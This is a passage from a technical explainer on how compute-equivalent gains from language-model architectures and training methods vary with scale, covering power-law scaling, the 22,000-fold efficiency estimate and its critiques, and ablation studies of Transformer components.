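# How the compute savings from AI architectures and training methods change with scale

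## What a compute-equivalent gain is and how it can depend on scale

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers train it on a large amount of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to improve its predictions. Language models have become much better since the early 2010s because developers have used far more computation for training and have gotten more out of each operation through new network designs, better training procedures and better training text. Researchers call these gains per operation algorithmic progress.

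Researchers usually express a compute-equivalent gain as a single number. For example, a new method might need four times less computation than an old one to train an equally good model. A single number is enough only if the saving is the same for small and enormous training runs, and for some of the most important advances it does not seem to be. The clearest candidate is the move from the LSTM, a leading network design for language until 2017, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, calls such advances "scale-dependent" because their advantage over earlier methods widens as compute grows.

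### Compute, loss and the power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For each token of training text, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more per parameter to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this approximation. A run with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

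Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 3 means a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because ordinary text is not fully predictable. After "she opened the", the next word might be door, letter or window, and no amount of training can make the choice certain. The loss of a perfect predictor is called the irreducible loss, E. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text. E is a property of the dataset, so it is the same for every model. Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they estimate it along with the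 rest of the curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 for its web text and cites fits from 1.68 to 2.01 on other web text. The loss above E is the excess loss, the only part that better training can reduce.

Excess loss falls with compute along a curve close to a power law:

L − E = A · C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to a series of runs of different sizes. The scaling exponent a sets how fast excess loss falls as compute grows. With a = 0.15, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess loss. For example, if E is 1.9 and one run reaches a loss of 3.9, a run with a hundred times the compute reaches 2.9. With a = 0.20, a 32-fold increase halves the excess loss. On logarithmic axes, excess loss plotted against compute is a straight line sloping downward,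 whose height depends on A and whose steepness depends on a.

The law is empirical. Kaplan and colleagues fit it over eight orders of magnitude of compute without the E term because their models showed no sign of levelling off, though they noted that the entropy of language must keep the loss above zero. Later researchers added E for a better fit. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as E + P/N^α + Q/D^β, where P and Q are constants, the second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little text. If a developer divides every compute budget optimally between N and D, both penalties shrink at the same rate, as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), which gives a law in C alone. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give an exponent of about 0.154.

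The power law assumes that a developer divides compute well between model size and training text, and a bad division gives a higher loss than the law predicts. The law also doesn't hold at every scale. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their data, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local model whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

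### The gain as a single number

Suppose two methods train a model to the same loss:

- Old method: loss 3.0 after 8 × 10^20 FLOP
- New method: loss 3.0 after 2 × 10^20 FLOP

The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is 8/2 = 4. A gain is always measured relative to a reference algorithm, here the old method, so the same new method would have a different gain against a different predecessor.

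The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements measured on different tests. To calculate the gain, researchers train a model by the old method with compute C, measure how much better a model performs with the new method and the same C, and estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to do equally well. The gain is C′/C. Davidson and colleagues applied this to techniques that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but the same calculation works for training itself. Hernandez and Brown had used a similar idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They compared the compute needed to train 2018 models with the compute needed to scale up 2012 models to the same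 ability, allowing more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Multiplying a run's actual compute by its gain gives what they and others call effective compute.

Because scaling exponents are small, modest differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With an exponent of 0.15, lowering excess loss by 10% is equivalent to doubling compute. Measurement errors are magnified in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. At an excess loss of 1.0, that variation alone shifts the measured gain by about 14%.

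### The gain as a function of compute

The definition of a compute-equivalent gain allows the gain to vary with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replaced the single multiplier with a gain function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A multiplier of 4 then means that f(C) = 4 at one chosen value of C.

If both methods follow power laws, the function has a simple form. Let the old method have constants A_old and a, and the new one A_new and b. The new method matches the old when it uses an amount of compute, C_new, that makes the two excess losses equal:

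A_old · C^(−a) = A_new · C_new^(−b)

Solving for C_new gives

C_new = (A_new/A_old)^(1/b) · C^(a/b)

and dividing C by C_new gives the gain:

f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

E drops out because both methods train on the same text. The exponent on C matters most. If a = b, that exponent is zero and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same factor at every compute budget. On logarithmic axes, the new line is then parallel to the old one and shifted to the left. If the new line is steeper (b greater than a), the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues report this for the Transformer, with a fitted exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. If the new line is flatter, the gain shrinks with compute and eventually falls below 1, where the new method needs more compute than the old one to reach the same loss.

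A hypothetical example shows how much these cases can differ. An old method has an exponent of 0.15, and three new methods each save exactly a factor of 10 in compute when the old method's budget is 10^20 FLOP.

| Exponent of the new method | Gain at 10^16 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

A comparison at 10^20 FLOP alone would not distinguish the three new methods. At 10^16 FLOP, the method with the exponent of 0.20 appears to offer no benefit, and at 10^12 FLOP it would need ten times more compute than the old method. The method with the exponent of 0.12 appears to save a lot of compute in small runs, but it saves none at 10^24 FLOP and needs more compute than the old method beyond that.

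Once the slopes differ, "the gain at 10^24 FLOP" has two correct values for the same pair of curves, depending on which method's budget is 10^24 FLOP. The table uses the old method's budget. With the steepest rival, 10^24 FLOP of the old method equals 10^22 FLOP of the new, a gain of 100. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget instead. A run of 10^24 FLOP with the steepest rival matches an old-method run of about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a gain of about 460.

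The compute-equivalent gain is undefined at any loss the old method can't reach. For example, if the old method levels off at a loss of 3.2 while the new one reaches 3.0, no amount of compute lets the old method reach 3.0.

Other researchers describe the same distinction in other terms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, distinguishes a parallel shift of the curve from a change in its slope. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-independent advances, which help about equally at low and high compute, from compute-dependent ones, which help a great deal at high compute but do little or even hurt at low compute. It describes the difference between low and high as a continuum with no universal threshold. Neither label covers a gain that shrinks with scale, which the formula also allows.

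### The LSTM and the Transformer

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a recurrent network. It processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. Plain recurrent networks tend to lose information over long stretches. The LSTM adds a memory cell with gates, which take values between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) describes an input gate, which controls how much new information enters the cell, and an output gate, which controls how much of the cell's content affects the current output. The forget gate, added later, controls how much of the old content the cell keeps. The state stays the same size however long the text is. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a chip that can do thousands of operations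 at once cannot process the positions of a text in parallel.

In comparisons with the Transformer, "LSTM" normally means this older design, not its modern descendant, the xLSTM. In the experiments in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), the xLSTM reached lower training loss than Transformers for the same compute.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which has no running state. Its central operation is self-attention. For each token, the network computes a weight for every token in view and takes a weighted sum of their information. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the model stacks many such layers. In a model that predicts text, a mask hides later tokens, so each prediction depends only on what came before. Self-attention can use a token a thousand positions back in one operation, whereas an LSTM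 would have to preserve that token's information through a thousand updates. The chip can also work on all positions at once during training. However, the number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the text's length. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted as well as Transformers for tokens early in a passage but worse for later ones, which fits this difference in how the two designs use distant tokens.

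A compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP requires a lower loss for the same number of operations. Parallel processing does not itself provide this, because it saves time and leaves the number of operations unchanged. Sanderson and colleagues use parallelism for much of their argument that the Transformer's gain depends on scale, but parallelism only explains why very large Transformer runs are practical.

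### What counts as algorithmic progress

The term "algorithmic progress" usually covers more than algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls an algorithm twice as good if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Its data underlie the widely quoted estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The paper counts changes to architecture, optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) and software, as well as improvements in data quality. It excludes what developers do after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or prompting it to reason step by step.

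Epoch AI says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer because better data may account for most of the measured gains. It is therefore useful to separate the data from the model recipe, which consists of the architecture, the optimizer, the initialization (the parameters' starting values) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each parameter update). The derivation above works for changes to the recipe but less well for changes to the data, because a new dataset has its own irreducible loss and losses on different datasets are not comparable. To measure a gain from data, researchers have to give both models the same test.

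Counting FLOP also misses some real improvements. FlashAttention, which Ho and colleagues list among algorithmic innovations, computes attention faster and with less energy but does not change the number of operations, so its gain measured in FLOP is 1.

### Carrying a gain from one scale to another

Small runs use little compute, so researchers can try many ideas in them. If gains depend on scale, those trials can overstate or understate how much a method helps in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that hurt at small scale and would help only at scales nobody has tried. Published gains can mislead in the same way. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the paper that introduced the technique, but they observed that prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more.

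Fitting two curves and extending them gives an estimate of the gain at larger scales, but the estimate depends heavily on the slopes. For the steepest rival in the table, the gain grows as C^0.25, from 1 at 10^16 FLOP to 100 at 10^24. If small runs had determined that exponent only to within 0.05, the gain at 10^24 FLOP could be anywhere from about 40 to about 250.

Scale-dependence also makes it harder to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. A developer who keeps using the same rival method and raises the compute budget tenfold gets the effect of about 21.5 times more compute with the old method. An observer who divides out the tenfold increase and attributes the rest to algorithms would record a further 2.15-fold advance, even though nobody had invented a new method in that period.

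## The estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models comes from dividing out compute in this way. Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI and MIT, used published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given quality of prediction fell. They found that it halved about every eight months, which compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over nine years.

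### Fitting progress to 231 models

Ho and colleagues needed a benchmark that researchers had used at both ends of the period, so they chose the loss on three standard text collections. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 are made of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank is mostly newspaper text. Papers usually report this loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20. The team found about 410 models in 226 papers, but only about 231 had the test result, publication date, parameter count and training text size that the calculation needed. Of these, 103 were Transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. To stop papers with many models from dominating, the team kept at most three per paper, which removed about 50 from the main analysis.

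They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N · e^(g_N · t)

D_eff = D · e^(g_D · t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are constant growth rates. If g_D is 0.7, a model published a year later gets about twice as much out of each token. Putting these into the formula gives

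L = P · N^(−α) · e^(−α · g_N · t) + Q · D^(−β) · e^(−β · g_D · t)

The team left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it well from their data. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

The regression estimates β, which measures how fast loss falls as the training text grows, and the product β · g_D, which measures how fast loss falls from year to year when the size of the text stays the same. Dividing the product by β gives g_D. In the published fit, β is 0.030 and the product is 0.038, so g_D is about 1.27. The corresponding rate for parameters is close to zero, so almost all of the estimated progress comes from dividing one small, imprecise estimate by another. The 90% interval is 0.020 to 0.050 for β and 0.017 to 0.082 for the product.

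### From a halving time to 22,000

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications, combining 15 versions of the formula with six settings of a penalty on large coefficients. They compared the specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each data point from a model fitted to all the others. Their preferred version has separate constants for each text collection but shares the exponents and rates of progress. It gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the estimates from the different versions gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The "about eight months" in the paper's abstract is a rounded figure.

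The figure of 22,000 comes from the pooled estimate of one halving every 7.5 months. The nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, and two to the power of 14.4 is about 22,000. The calculation starts in 2014 because that is the date of the earliest model whose training compute the team knew, though later writers often attach the figure to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset.

Compounding makes the total very sensitive to the halving time:

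| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (fast end of pooled interval) | 133× | about 10^19 |
| 6.1 months (preferred version) | 3.9× | about 210,000 |
| 7.5 months (pooled estimate) | 3.0× | about 22,000 |
| 8 months (rounded figure) | 2.8× | about 12,000 |
| 22.5 months (slow end of pooled interval) | 1.4× | about 28 |

The paper expresses scepticism about the fast end of the range, and a gain of 10^19 is not credible. But the slow end is not absurd, and it would mean that algorithms became only 28 times more efficient, rather than 22,000 times.

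Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and they never observe a gain of even 10,000 times between two models in their data. They also tried a more direct method. They picked a well-known model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and measured how much less compute those used. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large Transformer, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later Transformer, it halved every 16.6 months. If those rates had held for nine years, compute efficiency would have improved about 600 times and 90 times, respectively. Each rate is estimated from a handful of models released over a few years, so these totals are weak evidence too, but they don't support the larger number.

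Some of the measured progress may come from better training text rather than better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. In another group's 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, WikiText perplexity fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when the training text included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources. That improvement equals three to four years of progress at the estimated rate. Ho's team expects such effects to be mostly noise that affects a small number of models. The team also says its method can't separate better text from better use of text.

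### Progress that depends only on the date

The most important assumption is that the efficiency gain doesn't depend on scale. The formula's growth terms contain t but not compute, so every model published on a given date gets the same multiplier, whether its developers used 10^17 or 10^24 FLOP. In the terms of the previous section, the gain function is flat, and the method measures the size of the gain under that assumption.

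If the 22,000-fold gain applied at every scale, a 2014 model trained with 10^18 FLOP could be matched in 2023 with about 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP, which is enough to train a network with one million parameters on about 7.6 million tokens. A 2023 run of 10^24 FLOP would equal a run of 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2014 methods. The dataset has no pair of models that could test either claim. Ho and colleagues say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods let an extremely small model match a much larger one, and they point out that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale.

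They did try to let the slopes change, in three ways:

- **Separate exponents for Transformers.** Transformers and other designs get their own α and β, and yearly progress continues as before.
- **Drifting exponents only.** The exponents change with the calendar, and there is no other progress.
- **Both.** The exponents drift, and the yearly multiplier also applies.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, the formula with both kinds of progress predicted left-out models as well as the preferred formula did, with an average squared error of 0.0486 for each. The formula with separate exponents for Transformers did slightly worse, at 0.0500. The formula with only drifting exponents had an error of 0.0630, about the same as a formula with no algorithmic progress. The published version refits all the formulas. Its ranking places the formula with both kinds of progress and the one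 with only drifting exponents ahead of the preferred formula, although the text still says that the preferred formula outperforms them.

The paper concludes that changes in slope have probably not been large. The failure of the drifting-exponent version does rule out the possibility that the slopes of all methods steepened smoothly over the years and nothing else improved. But the most important possibility here is that the Transformer has a steeper slope than the design it replaced, and the version that allows for this did about as well as the one that doesn't.

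A near-tie like this gives little evidence about which account is right. Later models in the dataset are also much larger, so a steeper slope would look much like a multiplier that grows every year. The two accounts make different predictions for old methods trained with enormous amounts of compute and new methods trained with very little, but the dataset has hardly any such models. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Cross-validation can't help, because it only tests predictions for models that resemble the others.

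The team also refitted the formula to only the non-Transformer models. The 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, where a negative halving time means that methods were getting worse. This is mostly noise from dropping half the data, but it means the estimate for the whole period depends heavily on including both kinds of model in one regression.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Any error in how the formula treats compute is therefore counted as algorithmic progress. The appendix cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as evidence that the usual formula, which multiplies compute by algorithmic quality, is misspecified.

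### Selection bias in the estimate

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a separate objection that would apply even if every gain were the same at every scale. The formula gives all developers the same algorithmic quality in the same year. Taken literally, this means that no leading company can have better methods than another leading company or a university in that year.

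Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for the year. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill assumes a very large model and no irreducible loss, which leaves only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln Q − β · ln D − β · g_D · t − β · ε

Ho and colleagues fit the same equation without the last term, because nobody recorded ε. This omission biases the estimated effect of D if ε and D are related. They probably are, because developers choose how much text to train on after seeing, in smaller experiments, how good their methods are. The regression then assigns part of the effect of ε to D.

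If developers with better methods use less text, the models trained on little text have lower losses than the amount of text alone would give them. Additional text then appears to help less than it really does, and the estimate of β comes out too low. Because the amount of text has also grown over the years, the regression attributes some of the improvement from text to the passage of time, and the estimate of β · g_D comes out too high. The estimated rate of progress is the second estimate divided by the first, so both errors raise it. If developers with better methods use more text, both errors reverse, and the regression understates progress.

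Whitfill argues that the correlation could be positive, because companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, or negative, because a company whose methods are good enough to lead with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a larger one.

To judge the size of the bias, Whitfill looks for an estimate of β that selection can't affect. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments provide one because they kept the methods fixed and varied only model size and the amount of training text. Whitfill puts the experimental value at about 0.37, the figure from a 2024 replication, compared with 0.04 in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper. Dividing the same numerator by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times lower.

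The factor of nine applies to the rate of improvement, not to the 22,000-fold total, so the halving time goes from 7.5 months to about five and a half years. There are then 1.6 halvings in nine years instead of 14.4, and the total gain falls from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", and there are good reasons not to accept it as an estimate. The ratio changes with its inputs. Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit put β at 0.28, which would give a factor of seven. The published version of Ho and colleagues' paper has 0.030 where the first version had 0.04, and combining 0.030 with Whitfill's 0.37 would give a factor of twelve.

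The exponent of 0.37 describes how excess loss falls, while the exponent of 0.04 describes how total loss falls. At a total loss of 3.0 and an irreducible loss of 1.9, a 10% cut in excess loss is only a 3.7% cut in total loss, so an exponent of 0.37 for excess loss would appear as about 0.14 for total loss. The yearly improvement would shrink in the same proportion, so the rate of progress, which is the yearly improvement divided by the exponent, would hardly change. This part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is therefore not evidence that the rate of progress was overstated. Ho and colleagues tried adding an irreducible loss, and their exponents barely moved. But their fit put the irreducible loss at about zero for WikiText-103, which can't be right for natural text, so we can't conclude much from this check.

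Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. When the correlation between ε and the logarithm of the dataset size was −0.5, the regression gave 93%. With a correlation of +0.5, it gave 16.5%. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much developers differ in a given year. Since a fairly strong correlation produced a twofold error, a ninefold error seems near the limit of what selection could cause, but a twofold error is enough to put the estimate of eight months in doubt. Anson Ho, the lead author of the original paper, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 review for Epoch AI.

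Whitfill also found an error in the original code, but according to the same review, correcting it did not change the numbers very much. The uncertainty grew between versions of the paper because of updated data. The first version gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, and the published one gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.5× to 64× a year.

### Other estimates of the rate

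Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute or the algorithm themselves. Hernandez and Brown did something similar for image classification in 2020. They re-implemented published models and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. This method doesn't require a formula for how loss depends on compute, but it measures efficiency at only one level of performance, which was very low by 2019 standards.

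Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), whose statistical approach Ho and colleagues later adapted for language, found that estimates for computer vision could vary about tenfold depending on whether researchers chose an easy or a difficult performance level. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaced perplexity with a capability score built from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumed that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and estimated the slope from three families of LLaMA models, which Meta released in several sizes. Models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences in quality between developers can't distort the slope, and selection bias is less of a problem than in the 2024 estimate.

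The estimated gain was about 6× a year, but it depended heavily on the model family. LLaMA gave 5×, LLaMA 2 gave 4×, and LLaMA 3.1, where extra compute appeared to help less, gave 20×. Across the three, the estimates ranged from 1× to 50×. The central estimate rose to 9× when the team looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of those with the best scores. The team says algorithmic progress could also change the slope, but they did not have enough data to test this, so they assumed scale-independence, as the 2024 paper had.

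Epoch AI's 2026 review collects these and other estimates. Scher's 2025 estimate uses the direct method of comparing models of equal performance and has a median of 16× a year. In 2025, Whitfill and two co-authors estimated 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×. Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike the 2024 estimate, it includes the training that developers do after the main run. Ho says this guess might change from one day to the next, and doubts its implication that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar architecture.

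| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computer vision | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Score built from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

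More recent work has not narrowed the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2× to 6× a year, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into one of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Unlike the others, the main estimate measures how fast the compute needed to run a trained model falls for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli uses the pooled number in a model of whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs together.

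In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach on each of six benchmarks with a given amount of pretraining compute. They then checked whether curves fitted to earlier models also held for later ones. The curves held on four of the six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising. If methods were improving several-fold every year for all abilities, one would expect the curves to move on more than a minority of benchmarks. Scores can't rise much on a benchmark that models have nearly saturated, though, so this result is better evidence against a single rate for all abilities than it is for a slow rate.

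## Small-scale ablations that recover less than a hundredfold gain

A statistical estimate gives a total for algorithmic progress, while ablation experiments can identify the inventions behind it. In an ablation, researchers train a model with a modern recipe, train it again with one component switched back to its older version, and compare the compute the two runs need to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the best-known changes to the Transformer since 2017 and found gains totaling far less than 22,000-fold.

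### One component at a time

The team started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and trained it on about 72 million tokens of web text, or 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that took roughly 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. Most models in Ho and colleagues' dataset used at least 250 times more. Most of the 3.6 million parameters are probably in the table that gives each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens its own vector, which leaves few for the attention and feed-forward layers whose design the experiments vary.

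The team measured the gains at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach. Models this small predict badly, and at that loss they typically give the right token a probability of 0.5%. The team tried at least three learning rates (the size of each parameter update) for each variant, because a component can look worse than it is if the learning rate doesn't suit it.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
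|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position information | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalization | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

The activation function is the nonlinear step inside each feed-forward network. GeLU applies a fixed curve to each number, while SwiGLU also multiplies the result by a learned gate. The gate needs extra parameters, which the 1.17× figure already accounts for.

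Self-attention on its own treats a text as an unordered set of tokens, so the model needs information about their positions. The 2017 Transformer added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each token's vector. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

Normalization rescales the numbers in the network to keep them in a workable range. The 2017 design did this after each attention or feed-forward block, and most current designs do it before. RMSNorm leaves out LayerNorm's step of subtracting the average. The schedule sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training. The SGD optimizer applies one learning rate to all parameters, while AdamW adapts the step for each one.

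These figures are rough. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on text length, and they used passages of only 128 tokens. They cite earlier estimates of 10% to 70%. They tested SGD with a small batch size and settings that another group had found to work well for it, and they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer using SGD with larger batches. A developer who needs large batches would therefore probably gain more than 1.67× from AdamW. The appendix also describes the starting model inconsistently. It lists the activation function as GeLU but calls the model identical to the team's "Modern" Transformer, which uses SwiGLU.

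FLOP counts also leave out training stability. RMSNorm and better schedules save little compute, but they make runs less likely to fail, and a failed run can waste far more compute than a 9% gain saves.

To test whether the same gains would appear in a large run, the team trained two complete recipes, one modern and one from about 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern recipe and 0.089 for the older one. The team treats these as nearly equal and concludes that none of the individual changes depends much on scale. Taken literally, though, the small difference would double the modern recipe's advantage between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. Even then, these components would fall far short of explaining a gain in the thousands.

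### Why the gains do not multiply

Researchers usually estimate total algorithmic progress by multiplying the savings from individual methods. If one method saves a factor of 2 and another a factor of 3, they expect the two together to save a factor of 6. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with the older recipe, which they call the "Retro" Transformer. It reverts to GeLU, sinusoidal positions, LayerNorm after each block and the inverse-square-root schedule all at once, but keeps AdamW.

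The modern recipe needed 1.33 times less compute than the Retro Transformer. The predicted reduction was 3.55 times, from multiplying the individual gains in the table and including a few per cent for the schedule.

The team explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping old parts into the modern car one by one and multiplying the losses would therefore overestimate how much better the modern car is. The parts of an old recipe also suited one another. For example, the best LSTMs mostly used SGD or a simpler relative of Adam, even though Adam helps Transformers.

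The full step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer shows a similar shortfall. The modern Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with 7.9 times less compute, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. This adds little confirmation, because the 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by a gain of about 6 for moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Replacing the 3.55 with the measured 1.33 lowers the product to about 8, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the same four components.

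The size of the shortfall also depends on how one measures it. According to a footnote in the paper, the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from power laws fitted to runs of many sizes. Reading the gains off individual training curves instead puts the modern recipe 2.7× ahead of the Retro Transformer and 5.9× ahead of the LSTM.

| Method of measurement | Modern over Retro | Modern over LSTM | Retro over LSTM (implied) |
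|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted power laws | 1.33× | 7.9× | 5.9× |
| Individual training curves | 2.7× | 5.9× | 2.2× |
| Product of single gains | 3.55× | 21.7× | 6.1× |

The footnote implies that the single-component gains came from training curves, since the team used power laws only where they had fitted them. If so, the fairer comparison is 2.7 against 3.55, and the gains are only mildly sub-multiplicative, with the four components together falling short of the product of their separate gains by a factor of about 1.3 rather than 2.7.

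The choice between power laws and training curves also changes which invention appears to matter more. With the power laws, the original Transformer accounts for most of the improvement over the LSTM, and the later refinements add a third. With the training curves, the refinements matter slightly more than the Transformer. The total gain at this tiny scale, 6- to 8-fold, is fairly solid despite the uncertain split.

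### The 290-fold gap

Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test everything, so they took rough figures from the literature for three more sources of progress:

- **Mixture of experts**, about 2×. The model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token.
- **Better training data**, about 3×.
- **Better tokenizers**, about 1.6×. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens.

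Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives 75.8. The estimate of 22,000 is 290 times larger.

The 75.8 is probably too high. It comes from multiplying four gains together, which the team's own experiments give reason not to do. They treat 3× as an upper limit for data, and they leave both data and tokenizers out of their main totals as too uncertain. The tokenizer figure comes from a finding that inefficient tokenization can raise training costs by 68%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that this comparison is unrealistic because it sets good practice against a tokenizer built from English text and then used on many languages. Without data and tokenizers, the total is about 16 and the gap is closer to 1,400-fold.

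But the size of the gap also depends on the 22,000-fold figure. Ho and colleagues' comparison with Megatron-LM gives a gain of about 600-fold, which would leave only an eightfold gap. The slow end of their interval gives a 28-fold gain, which would leave no gap.

If the estimated 22,000-fold gain is roughly right, the small experiments must be missing much of it. Gundlach and colleagues think the difference comes from scale, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They may instead have left some methods out of their count.

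### A second team's ablations

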